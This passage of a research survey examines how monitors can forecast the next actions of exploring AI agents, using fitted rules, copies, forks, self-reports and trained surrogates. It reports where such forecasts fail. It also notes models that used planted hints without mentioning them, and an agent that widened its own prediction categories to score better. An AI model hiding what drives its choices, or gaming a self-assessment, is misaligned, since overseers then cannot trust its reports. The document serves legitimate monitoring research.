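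Repetition was strongest in several of the models that performed worst. Extended reasoning generally reduced it and brought the memory setting closer to perfect accumulation. Extended reasoning also cut losses from poor final answers by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor sampling by only 3.0. Humans still sampled better than every language model. The best sampling strategy in this task is to always choose the available button most likely to be biased, which is fully predictable apart from ties. The models' weaker sampling therefore made them harder to forecast than an ideal agent.

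### Why a habit can help the forecaster and hurt the agent

Sticking with an early winner has the opposite effect. Suppose two arms give a reward 65% and 30% of the time. An agent starts with one at random, switches after each failure, and stays for good with the first arm that succeeds. Only the first choice is random, so an observer who knows the rule and sees the outcomes can predict all the others. But in 27% of runs the agent settles on the worse arm, where it earns 0.35 less reward per pull, on average, than the better arm would give.

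When new results no longer affect an agent's choices, an observer can predict those choices without knowing the rewards, but the agent can't use the rewards to correct a mistake. High forecast accuracy doesn't show that an agent explores badly, however, because UCB1 explores well and is still predictable.

A learner can also suddenly abandon a habit seen in its log, and a forecaster who always predicts a repeat will miss every switch. A fitted rule is useful to a monitor only if it raises the predicted probability of a switch before the switch happens, for instance because the favoured arm has just failed three times.

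### Whether language-model agents sample or investigate

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current language-model agents explore stochastically rather than out of curiosity. The model's weights stay fixed, so raising the temperature, drawing several answers or searching over lines of reasoning changes only how the system samples from the model's output distribution, and new results change only the context.

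They call a system "curious" only if it predicts how the environment will respond to its actions, improves those predictions during the task, chooses the actions it expects will improve them most, and keeps what it has learned after the context is gone. Their example is an agent that studies a new material. A stochastic agent generates varied hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order, while a curious one works out what each competing hypothesis predicts for every possible experiment and runs the experiment that best separates them.

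The curious agent's next experiment follows from its hypotheses, so a forecaster who knows them can work out the choice, as with the pure-exploration agents described earlier. But knowing what the stochastic agent could learn from each experiment would not improve a forecast of its choice.

The fitted models support the argument for some systems but not others. Adding an uncertainty bonus to the value-only rule raises the average probability from 68.0% to 68.3% for GPT-4o-mini, as expected if its exploration were undirected. For DeepSeek-R1 it rises from 69.8% to 76.6%, so R1's choices do depend on its uncertainty. Amayuelas and colleagues could accept this result, because they define curiosity by how a system computes its actions rather than how it behaves. They also leave open whether computation within the context could partly substitute for updating a model. Monitoring doesn't require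 settling this dispute, only checking whether including uncertainty improves the forecast for the agent being watched.

### Inferring the beliefs of an agent that is still learning

The methods so far assume that the observer sees the rewards. In *inverse* problems, the observer tries to infer the agent's goals or beliefs from its actions. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and looks for rewards that would make it so. This assumption fails for a learner, whose early choices include mistakes and experiments.

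Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) developed a method for this case in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information before each choice. The paper's main example is the allocation of livers for transplant, where the information describes the patient and the organ. Doctors' views of which features matter have changed over the years. The records contain the cases and decisions but not how the doctors judged the results.

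Their model assumes that the agent has beliefs about how much each feature contributes to the reward. At each step, the agent draws one set of weights ρ from those beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and picks action a with probability proportional to

exp( α · ρ·x[a] ),

where x[a] describes the action in its context and α controls how consistently the agent picks the best one. A reward then updates the beliefs by Bayes' rule. The observer has neither the rewards nor the beliefs, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the true weights and the starting beliefs, and sampling sequences of beliefs that would explain the choices. A second version drops the Bayesian update and assumes only that behaviour changes smoothly over time.

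The method outputs a history of the agent's beliefs, and the last entry can be used to forecast its next action. Hüyük and colleagues designed it to audit past decisions, so forecasting would be a new use. The method could suit language-model agents whose logs record which documents they opened but not how useful they found them.

Other researchers observe a learner instead to find the true rewards, so that another system can perform the task well. For this, a demonstrator that is still exploring can be more informative than an expert. An expert who always pulls arm A reveals only that A is the best. But if a UCB1 agent has pulled A 900 times and B 100 times, its scores for the two arms should be about equal, and an observer who knows the agent's rule can calculate from the two exploration bonuses that B's average reward is about 0.25 lower than A's. As Hüyük and colleagues point out, methods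 with this aim recover the true rewards but not the agent's changing beliefs, and its next exploratory action depends on those beliefs.

### Several strategies can fit the same choices

Two different rules can give nearly the same probabilities on every history in the log. For GPT-4o-mini, the average log scores of Zhang and colleagues' four rules lie between −0.385 and −0.381, so an observer would need about 750 choices to favour the best rule over the worst by 20 to 1. For DeepSeek-R1, the scores range from −0.360 to −0.168, and about 16 choices would be enough.

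Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights within each rule are identifiable if the histories vary enough, meaning that no two sets of weights give the same probabilities. They also accurately recovered the softmax rule's weights from artificial choices generated by that rule. Both results assume that the agent follows the fitted rule. When they fitted the softmax rule to epsilon-greedy agents, which ignore uncertainty, the estimated bonus for uncertainty rose from −4.5 at ε = 0.1 to 27 at ε = 0.9. An observer who relied on these weights would wrongly conclude that the first agent strongly avoids uncertainty and the second strongly seeks it.

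Hidden beliefs make the problem worse. Suppose an agent draws values from beliefs with total uncertainty TU and then adds independent random noise with standard deviation s to the comparison. It picks arm 1 with probability

Φ( V / √(TU² + s²) ).

An agent with TU = 2 and no added noise behaves exactly like one with TU = 1.2 and added noise s = 1.6. Their choices start to differ only as evidence accumulates, because learning reduces TU but not s.

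Rules that fit the log about equally well can still disagree about the next action. The softmax rule explains part of DeepSeek-R1's behaviour as a habit of repeating, so it predicts a repeat with 94% probability when both arms are equally good and equally well known. The rule with w₁, w₂ and w₃ includes no such habit and predicts 50%. On held-out choices, the softmax rule's average probability is 82.3% and the other rule's is 84.5%. The log contains few near-ties that could settle the disagreement, because the arms' true averages differ by less than 2 points in only 11% of games. An observer unsure which rule is right can average the two forecasts, weighting each rule by how well it has predicted so far. This gives a more cautious probability for a repeat, but only choices made at near-ties can show which rule is correct. Schmied and colleagues could write histories that separated frequency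 from value, but an observer with only the log has to wait for such a history to occur.

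## Asking the agent itself or a copy of it

Fitted rules are least reliable when two actions are nearly tied, because a small error in the rule reverses the prediction. A monitor with access to the agent's model can use that model as the predictor instead of a fitted rule. It can run full copies on the same history and count how often they choose each action, fork the running agent and force an early tool call, or ask the model in words what it would do. These methods differ mainly in how much warning they give and how closely they reproduce the process that produces the real action.

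### Running full copies and counting their actions

The monitor saves the exact input for the agent's next step, including the instructions, the tool descriptions and the latest result. It then runs n copies of the same model on this input, with the agent's sampling settings but new random seeds. Each copy reasons and writes an action, and the monitor stops it before the action executes. The share of copies that choose an action estimates the probability that the agent will choose it. AD and DPT-style networks don't need this procedure because one forward pass gives their exact action probabilities.

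A single copy is a weak forecaster of a random agent, because the two draw independently and agree only with probability

Σ_a π(a)².

In the two-arm Thompson sampling example, a single copy's action matches the agent's 57.7% of the time. Predicting the most common action among several copies is right 61.0% of the time with three copies, 66.4% with 11, and about 69% with 31. With many copies, accuracy reaches the ceiling of 69.6%.

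A handful of copies also makes the agent look more predictable than it is. With three copies in this example, the most common action has an average share of 79%, although the agent takes its likelier arm only 69.6% of the time. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound such errors. For an action named in advance, the share among n copies lies within

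√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence the margin is 0.43 for 10 copies and 0.30 for 20, and a margin of 0.05 requires 738. This bound covers the worst case. For an action with a probability of 0.3, about 320 copies give the same precision.

Rare actions are harder to predict this way. If an action has probability p, the chance that none of n copies takes it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, that chance is 37% with 100 copies and 5% with 300. To have a 95% chance of seeing a rare action at least once, a monitor needs about 3/p copies, which is about 3,000 for an action of probability 0.1%.

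A monitor that can read token probabilities can sometimes manage with fewer copies. After each copy has reasoned, the monitor records the probability of the action it is checking for, then averages over the copies. If every line of reasoning leaves that action a 1% chance, one copy is enough to measure that chance. But if one line of reasoning in a hundred leads to the action with certainty, the monitor still needs a copy that produces that reasoning, and 100 copies again miss it 37% of the time.

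Exploration can also spread the probability over many alternatives. If an agent is equally likely to send any of 100 search queries, the queries sent by ten copies will include the agent's actual query only 9.6% of the time. The monitor can detect this situation with the Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool for counting unseen species. It puts the chance that the agent takes an action no copy took at roughly the share of copies whose action was unique. If eight of ten copies sent queries that no other copy sent, the chance of a new query is about 80%, but the estimate doesn't identify which query it will be.

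### How often agents agree with themselves

Mehta's data show how much real agents vary between runs on the same question. Four models each answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several articles, ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The agents had tools to search, retrieve a document and give the answer. Ten runs on a question produced an average of 2.3 different action sequences for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

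Mehta also measured how often pairs of runs agreed at each step. At the first step, where all runs share the same history, this rate estimates the accuracy of a single copy. For Llama it was 0.38. The largest probability in any distribution lies between the agreement rate, Σπ², and its square root, so even an unlimited number of copies would correctly predict Llama's first action only 38% to 62% of the time. The agent had only three tools and a search was the natural first move, so the runs probably disagreed mostly about the wording of the query.

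Llama's agreement fell to 0.27 at the second step and 0.13 at the third, while Claude's was still 0.74 at the second step. By then the runs had different histories, so a monitor could achieve higher rates by starting fresh copies from the agent's real history at every step.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured the consistency of tool choices and arguments separately. Six models each performed 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1.0, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between two runs' sequences of tool names averaged 0.87. The overlap between their arguments averaged 0.69, and fell to 0.52 on deliberately vague requests such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. These vague tasks are the closest to exploration because the agent has to work out an approach, but there were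 only four of them.

Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it didn't predict whether the agent completed the task. The variation may still matter for monitoring, since the argument may determine which file a command deletes.

Full copies give little advance notice because they reason for about as long as the agent does and so finish at about the same time. Instead of making the agent wait for them, the monitor could let the agent write its action and hold that action for inspection, which takes one run and reveals the action with certainty. Copies are useful for estimating what else the agent might do. Forecasting the action earlier requires a way to skip the reasoning.

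### Forking the agent before it finishes reasoning

*SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses such a shortcut to make agents faster. Agents spend much of their time waiting for tools, so SPORK starts the likely tool call while the model is still reasoning. After the main run produces its first token, the controller sends a second request, or fork, with the same input, so the server can reuse the work it has already done on the prompt. The controller adds the opening characters of a tool call to the fork, which forces it to write a call immediately. The main run continues undisturbed, and the controller compares the two calls once the main run writes its own.

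A fork of the agent takes about 0.35 seconds, compared with 2 to 20 seconds for the reasoning in the experiments, so it could give a monitor several seconds of warning. In one example, the fork produced the exact search query that the main run wrote about 2,000 tokens later.

Forks of Qwen3-32B, an open model, predicted the right tool 74.6% to 99.6% of the time on five benchmarks. The highest score was on HotpotQA, where the agent had only one tool, so it is less impressive than it looks. The forks scored 98.3% on GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants, where the agent had two tools. The lowest score was on τ²-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests with 30 tools across two domains.

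Arguments are much harder to predict early. Bai and colleagues replayed recorded reasoning on GAIA and forked it at six points. A fork at the start of the reasoning got both the tool and its arguments exactly right only 7.6% of the time. Exact matches rose to 61.0% after 80% of the reasoning and 97.5% at the end. All runs took the most probable token at each step, so random sampling explains almost none of the early errors. Early forks fail mainly because they skip the reasoning in which the model works out its query. If the agent sampled its tokens, that randomness would add to the error.

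On GAIA, the fork's own probabilities help show when to trust the tool name. The average probability over the name was 0.90 when the fork was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. On τ²-bench with reasoning switched off, it was about 0.98 in both cases, so it could not be used to spot wrong names. Confidence in the name is also a poor guide to whether the arguments are right. On GAIA, the arguments were nearly always wrong at the start even though the name was nearly always right.

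Bai and colleagues turned this confidence into a filter that requires every token of the name to have a probability of at least 0.90. On 997 forks, the filter rejected 77% but kept every correct one, and 88% of those it kept were correct. Only about a fifth of all the forks were therefore correct, far below the 98.3% from the replayed runs. The controller forks again when confidence is low, which adds difficult cases to the sample, but this may not explain the whole gap. They also chose the threshold on the same forks they used to score it, so it would need testing on new data before being used in a monitor.

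A fork that is forced to write a tool call also can't predict that the agent will call no tool. This happened on 11 turns of τ²-bench. Bai and colleagues judged that the agent should have made nine of the calls the fork wrote on those turns, which is useful for improving the agent, but the calls were still wrong as predictions of what it did.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a newer model, failed more seriously when it used its native format for tool calls. Its forks nearly always wrote valid calls but named the right tool only 4.5% of the time, because they predicted the tool that would achieve the final goal instead of the next intermediate one. This error is particularly bad for monitoring exploration, since the intermediate steps are often the ones that gather information. Switching to another format avoided the problem.

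### The gap between an agent and an outside predictor

*Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also aims to reduce waiting time. It compares an agent's forecasts of its own tool calls with forecasts by smaller related models. Each predictor received the agent's trajectory, followed by a short prewritten thought stating that the next step was a tool call, and then wrote one call. The agent continued independently, so the forecast did not affect its actions.

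On MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions, the agent was Qwen3-4B. Its predictions of its own next call were exact matches 25.3% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 4.3% for the 0.6-billion-parameter one. Bai and colleagues found a similar gap when Qwen3-4B predicted Qwen3-32B's calls. The table gives the rate of exact matches, including arguments, for the agent and for the best outside model in each comparison.

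| Agent | Benchmark | Outside model | Agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (Ji and colleagues) | MuSiQue | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (Ji and colleagues) | τ-bench, airline | 25.4% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Ji and colleagues) | MuSiQue | 16.2% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Ji and colleagues) | τ-bench, airline | 32.8% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-32B (Bai and colleagues) | GAIA | 5.6% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B (Bai and colleagues) | HotpotQA | 16.1% | 29.6% |
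| Qwen3-32B (Bai and colleagues) | τ²-bench | 59.0% | 79.2% |

The agent predicted its own actions better than the outside models did in every comparison, but those models were all smaller than the agent. They may have done worse because they were different models or because they were weaker ones. Only a comparison with an outside model at least as capable as the agent could separate these explanations. Small predictors trained on the agent's own behaviour are a separate case.

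Ji and colleagues then trained the agents to predict their own next tool calls. They first fine-tuned each model on successful trajectories and examples of next-call prediction. They followed this with reinforcement learning, alternating four updates that rewarded solving tasks with eight that rewarded prediction. The prediction reward was zero if the predicted tool was wrong, and otherwise was the average word overlap between the predicted and actual arguments. The training targets came from the agent's own latest runs, so they changed as the agent changed.

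Qwen3-4B's exact-match rate, averaged over five benchmarks, rose from 29.1% before training to 44.1% after the warm-up and 61.2% after reinforcement learning. The figures for Qwen3.5-4B were 33.2%, 48.9% and 66.3%. Task success stayed about the same or improved slightly. Some of the skill carried over to unfamiliar tasks. A Qwen3-4B model trained only on search questions improved from 35.6% to 45.6% on airline requests, although its success at handling those requests fell from 21.6% to 17.6%.

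Higher scores could mean a better predictor or a more predictable agent. Both modes share the same weights, and Ji and colleagues score the trained predictor against the trained agent's calls. If training made the agent phrase its searches in a more standard way, the score would rise even if the predictor had not improved. Asking the trained model to predict the original agent's calls would help separate the two effects. A more predictable agent may suit a monitor, but an agent that has narrowed its searches may also explore less.

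The paper is also ambiguous about what the predictor receives. The text describes the input as everything immediately before the call, which would include the agent's latest reasoning, but the formula ends with the previous call, which would leave out that reasoning and the previous call's result. This matters because, in Bai and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning accounted for most of the accuracy on arguments.

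### Whether these scores apply to exploratory steps

Neither group scored exploratory calls separately from routine ones. If 80% of the calls were routine, the trained Qwen3-4B could have reached its 61.2% average with 75% accuracy on routine calls and 6% on exploratory ones.

The available evidence suggests that exploratory calls are harder to predict. The tool set in these benchmarks is small and fixed, so a new call differs mostly in its arguments, which early forks predict worst. Exact matches are also more common on customer-service tasks, where a call often copies a booking number or name from the conversation, than on search questions, where the agent has to compose new text.

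An exact match may be a stricter test than a monitor needs. When Bai and colleagues' forks failed to match the real call exactly on GAIA, they still shared a median of 18 initial tokens with it, often 35% to 50% of the call. Some of that overlap is only the fixed format and the tool name. But a monitor used to predict whether an agent will search for a person's home address could accept many wordings of the query. It would need a score based on the type of action, with the types chosen before the test.

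Exploration is also harder to define for these agents than for bandits. A research agent has no simple record of average rewards, so the log doesn't show which call looked best. A workable substitute is to count a call as exploratory if it uses a tool for the first time or includes an argument that appears nowhere in the history. The forecaster's accuracy on those calls could then be compared with simple baselines, such as always predicting the most common tool. On HotpotQA, which has only one tool, that baseline would get every tool name right.

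### Asking the model what it would do

The easiest method is to give the model the history and ask which action it would take next. The monitor should ask in a separate context and then discard the answer, because otherwise the question and answer become part of the agent's history and may change the action being predicted.

Researchers have asked models to predict their own behaviour mainly as a test of introspection. In 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained other models to predict the first model's behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains that Binder and colleagues count a model as introspective if it predicts properties of its own outputs better than another model can from the same prompt. Their fine-tuned models passed this test, and they concluded that a model has access to information about itself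 that its behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

Song and colleagues (2025), who are not the group that wrote *Reward Is Enough*, disputed this conclusion. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), they compared 21 language models' explicit statements about language with the probabilities the models gave to actual sentences. They attributed the agreement to similarity between models. On this view, a model predicts itself well only because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model.

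*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a model can model itself better than others can and attributes this to its access to its own learned abstractions, but finds no proof that models are aware of their own processing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also judges the evidence for privileged access to be mixed. A monitor can use the agent's own model as a predictor whether the advantage comes from privileged access or from similarity to the agent. The difference matters to an outsider without access to that model, because if the advantage comes from similarity, a sufficiently similar model should predict the agent almost as well.

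*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a useful control. Models judged the sampling temperature used to generate a sentence. The experiment compared a model's report on its own sentence with judgments by the same model and by different models that received only the prompt and the sentence. An equivalent test for agents would give the same history to the agent's model and to a different, equally capable model. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) adds that the test should involve the model's arbitrary preferences. If a question has an obvious answer, a good predictor of ordinary text can answer correctly without knowing anything about the agent.

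Some models can partly describe how they choose. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reviews experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to give random weights to the attributes of options, then asked them to report those weights. The reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove the choices. Models without this fine-tuning could not guess the weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so common sense doesn't explain the result. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

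The fine-tuned models might also have been retrieving a stored fact about their preferences instead of observing the decision as they made it. This matters especially for an in-context learner, because a fact stored in the weights can't change as the history grows. It could describe the agent correctly at the first step and be wrong by the fiftieth. A copy that runs on the full history doesn't have this problem.

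Running the agent also did better than asking it in a related test by Mehta, which tried to detect wrong answers. Each method was measured by the chance that it gave a wrong answer a higher warning score than a right one, which is 0.50 for guessing. Disagreement between repeated runs scored 0.65 to 0.74 across three models, while the models' stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55. Combining the two was no better than disagreement alone. Detecting errors is different from predicting actions, but these results give little reason to trust a model's statements over its behaviour.

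A stated reason can also omit what drives a choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. A monitor that relied on the model's explanation would miss the hints' influence, but a copy given the same prompt would be influenced by them too.

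*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes an agent that tried to predict its own actions without being told to. It predicted that it would start the next cycle by sending a message, but it read its notes instead. It then changed the experiment to predict only whether the action would be internal or external. A forecaster can improve its score by broadening the categories in this way, though one case isn't enough to estimate how often agents predict correctly.

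### Giving the copy the same history, without side effects

A copy that lacks the latest result can be confidently wrong. In the running example, a UCB1 agent returns to A after B's third further failure, but a copy that hasn't received that result still picks B. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, the monitor can run one set of copies for each possible result in advance, then discard the set that doesn't apply. This isn't practical for a web search, which has too many possible results.

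The monitor should give the copy the recorded result instead of letting it fetch its own. Bai and colleagues note that live search services can return different results for identical queries. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists other inputs that a replay must keep fixed, including retrieved documents, stored memories, the available tools and any policies. If these differ, the second run isn't a repeat of the first, even if the user's request is the same.

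The copy's sampling settings must also match the agent's. Mehta initially found that Gemini 3 Pro produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7. The service didn't fully apply the temperature until Mehta also changed top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens. A copy with a different top-p value could have made the agent look almost perfectly predictable.

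Copies can also alter the environment they share with the agent. If a copy sends an email or changes a database, running the preview causes the damage it was meant to detect in advance. These changes may also affect what the agent and the other copies encounter. Tools that store changes therefore break the assumption of independent runs behind Mehta's error bound.

Bai and colleagues avoid this problem by starting calls early only for tools on a read-only list, and Ji and colleagues recommend dry runs, rollback or human approval for other tools. These restrictions apply to systems that execute the predicted call to save time. A monitor that needs only the next action can read the call and stop the copy before the call runs, so it can safely preview even a destructive action. The problem returns if the copy has to continue for several steps, because it then needs results for calls that nobody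 has executed.

### Why identical copies can still disagree

A copy could in principle predict even a random draw. Language models sample tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose internal state determines every number it produces. Hydari and Iqbal show that a model's weights, context, decoding procedure, numerical environment and generator state together determine its output. If a copy shared all five with a Thompson sampler, their agreement in the running example would rise from 57.7% to 100%. A company that hosts its own agent could attempt this, but customers of a hosted model usually can't control all the computing conditions.

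Those conditions matter even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. In Mehta's test at that setting, five runs of Llama 3.1 70B produced an average of 2.3 different action sequences per question, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each produced one.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains one reason the same prompt can produce different tokens. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on how many requests the server processes together. Token scores can therefore differ slightly between batches, which can change which token is chosen when the top two scores are close.

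Running copies can itself create this difference. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B at a temperature of zero, alone and in batches of identical prompts. The output departed from the solo run at token 58 in a batch of eight, but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128. This is a single example, so it doesn't establish how common the effect is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems under different computing configurations. The outputs diverged at some point on over 90% of the examples with a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% at 32-bit precision.

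A fork reuses stored computation from the prompt, which is another source of error. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of this reuse on 80 tool-use episodes, with one request at a time and no random sampling. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token. When runs with reuse were compared to runs without it, 37.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's episodes diverged at 16-bit precision, and 82.5% diverged with weights compressed to four bits.

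These rates cover whole episodes of about ten requests each. If every request were equally likely to cause the first difference, the chance per request would be about 5% at 16 bits and 16% at four bits. Not every changed token changes the action, so a next-action forecast should be affected less than the episode rates suggest. The divergence disappeared when both runs used the same path and restored the same stored state, so a monitor should give the copy the same stored state that the agent uses.

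Server software can remove the effect of batching by fixing the order of additions, but *LLM-42* (2026) finds that doing so slows the system substantially and suggests that operators mostly reserve it for debugging and verification for that reason. Without that fix, numerical errors will probably make a copy choose differently from the agent most often when the agent's options are nearly tied, as they can be just before it switches to a different arm. A monitor that can read the token scores can detect a near-tie and report both options with their probabilities.

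## Separate models trained or prompted to predict the agent

A copy of the agent requires the agent's own model, and a full copy reasons for as long as the agent does. A surrogate is a separate model that imitates the agent's choices. It requires only records of past runs and the current history, so an outside monitor can use one without access to the agent's weights. A small surrogate also uses little enough compute to run at every step. In *LEAP*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter surrogate that predicted an action on τ²-bench in about 0.2 seconds, while the 32-billion-parameter agent took 12.4 seconds to choose one.

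A copy of the agent also repeats its mistakes, which helps the forecast. But if the monitor uses the same model to judge whether the predicted action is safe, it may overlook the same problem as the agent. A separate model is less likely to share the error. Its wrong predictions can also be useful, since an action that departs from the agent's known habits may deserve a closer look. Such alerts would currently be frequent. Xu and colleagues' surrogate missed 36% of decisions on τ²-bench, or about five in an average 14-step task.

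Most of the accuracies below come from systems that speed up agents by starting the predicted action early and discarding it if the prediction was wrong. A wrong prediction does these systems little harm. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Speculate with Memory* that the method is worthwhile at any accuracy above about 5%, but 5% accuracy would be useless to most monitors.

### Earlier observers of other agents

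In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network to predict the next action of simulated agents in small grid worlds. The network condensed an agent's past episodes into a summary of its character, then combined this with the current episode so far to make its prediction. Because it was trained on whole families of agents, it could make useful predictions about an unfamiliar agent after observing a few episodes. The agents had finished learning, so their past behaviour was a good guide to what they would do next.

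In *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether general language models could predict an agent's actions without special training. They gave Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 a window of the agent's recent states, actions and rewards and asked for its next action, using about 2,000 queries across seven control tasks. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the models beat the one-in-three accuracy of random guessing. They did worse on tasks with larger state and action spaces, such as controlling a robot arm that picks up objects. A longer history generally helped at first, but the benefit levelled off, and Llama 3 70B sometimes got worse.

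Lu and colleagues also had the models judge proposed next actions in MountainCar. Over 50 steps, the judgments agreed with the agent's real choices 52% to 67% of the time. A human reviewer scored the same judgments differently, partly because the agent sometimes took illogical actions, which the reviewer rejected. A predictor that works out what a sensible agent would do can also wrongly rule out such actions. Newer models should reason better about the tasks, but that won't help much with an agent whose experiments don't look sensible to an observer.

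### Predictors that work from a prompt

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) used fast models to predict an agent's next action in chess, online shopping and web search, and reported accuracy of up to 55%. That figure comes from chess, where GPT-5 chose moves with high reasoning effort and predicted them with low reasoning effort. One of three predicted moves matched the real one in 54.7% of rounds, so if the three were always different, each prediction was right 18% of the time on average. Because the same model chose and predicted the moves, this result is closer to self-prediction than to prediction by a separate model.

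In the shopping test, the predictor had to guess the customer's next message and then which calls the agent would make in response. Accuracy ranged from 22% to 38%, and pooling predictions from several models did better than using one. Ye and colleagues define accuracy as the share of predicted calls that turned out to be needed, so failing to predict a call doesn't lower it. A monitor would also need to know what share of the agent's actual calls the predictor had predicted.

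For web search, they used HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, and predicted the next call while the previous search was still running. One of three predictions was right up to 46% of the time. The shopping and search forecasts are harder than the chess forecast in one respect, because the predictor first has to guess the latest message or search result.

A monitor could check all three predicted actions for danger, but at most one of three different actions can come next, so some warnings would concern actions that never happen. Exact prediction is also difficult when the agent writes free-form commands. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that predictions of the next action were exactly right 20.9% of the time on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks take place on the command line.

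### Adding a memory of past runs

Li and colleagues gave a prompted predictor three kinds of memory. A transition table records how often one type of action follows another, and how often the runs containing that transition succeeded. An episodic memory retrieves similar situations from past runs, with the actions and arguments the agent used. The third memory counts recurring errors. Once the predictor has confused the same two actions three times, its prompt includes an instruction to avoid the wrong one.

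The main predictor was GPT-4.1-mini, and the agents ran on GPT-5.4 or GPT-5-mini. The table gives its accuracy on the four benchmarks where it predicted actions. WebArena and VisualWebArena test agents that use websites. The last two columns split the results with memory by whether the agent completed its task.

| Benchmark | No memory | Best memory | Successful runs, with memory | Failed runs, with memory |
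|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 19.8% | 23.7% | 28.3% | 21.0% |
| VisualWebArena | 12.5% | 17.4% | 19.7% | 16.1% |
| τ²-bench | 12.7% | 19.9% | 21.2% | 17.0% |
| HotpotQA | 20.5% | 27.5% | 34.6% | 18.5% |

Memory helped on every benchmark, by 3.9 to 7.2 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of up to 2.5 times comes from a household simulation in which the system predicted the environment's response instead of the agent's action. The scores on the first three benchmarks count only read-only actions, because the system can't safely start any other kind early. They don't show how well the system predicts irreversible actions, which matter most to a monitor.

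Which model is used as the predictor can matter more than whether it has memory. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.4-nano reached 23.9% without memory, above GPT-4.1-mini's 19.9% with it. On WebArena, GPT-4.1-mini did better, with 23.7% against 16.3% for GPT-5.4-nano with memory. An operator would have to test candidate predictors on the specific agent and task.

Some of the errors are unrelated to the agent's strategy. Web agents select a button or link by a number that the software assigns when the page loads, and the predictor can't know that number before it has the page. A monitor that only needs to predict the kind of action could ignore these errors.

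### Training a small model on the agent's actions

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned small models to predict the agent's action from its context. To collect training data, they ran the agent on a set of tasks and saved the context and chosen action at each step. They discarded the agent's reasoning and didn't need its token probabilities. Each predictor learned from 932 to 1,254 examples, drawn from 60 to 250 tasks, and training typically took minutes on one GPU.

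The next table gives the share of decisions on which each predictor matched Qwen3-32B, the main agent. OpenAGI and TaskBench are planning benchmarks, and BFCL is a set of multi-turn conversations in which the agent calls functions. A match requires the same tool and arguments, except on OpenAGI, where an action is only a tool name.

| Benchmark | 0.6B model, untrained | 0.6B model, trained | Agent's model, reasoning off | Agent's model, reasoning on |
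|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAGI | 12.8% | 75.0% | 76.6% | 97.3% |
| TaskBench | 25.0% | 75.2% | 84.8% | 96.9% |
| τ²-bench | 8.0% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 65.0% |
| BFCL | 2.0% | 66.7% | 62.6% | 91.9% |

On τ²-bench, the trained surrogate predicted the agent much better than the agent's own model did with reasoning off, even though that model is about 50 times larger. Skipping the reasoning changes many of the agent's decisions there, and the surrogate had learned from decisions made with reasoning. The surrogate also came within 1.3 points of a full rerun. The recorded actions on this benchmark were generated with random sampling, so no rerun could match them all. The τ²-bench comparison uses only 14 tasks, and the BFCL row uses 10.

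The BFCL score combines easy and hard decisions. Of the 99 test decisions, 36 were to end the turn, and the surrogate predicted 35 of those correctly. It predicted 31 of the 63 tool calls correctly (49%). If exploratory actions are mostly tool calls, the 49% figure is the relevant one.

An operator can also train the surrogate while the agent is working. Xu and colleagues started with the untrained model and retrained it after each batch of tasks. On OpenAGI, agreement reached 53% after 25 tasks, 67% after 75 and 74% after 250. On τ²-bench, it was 34% after 10 tasks, 58% after 20 and 66% after 60, slightly above the surrogate trained in advance. Another method required less training because it updated the previous version on the newest tasks plus a sample of older ones. It ended at about the same accuracy, though its accuracy fell temporarily from 69.8% to 63.5% after one OpenAGI batch.

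### How much of the gain comes from learning the agent's habits

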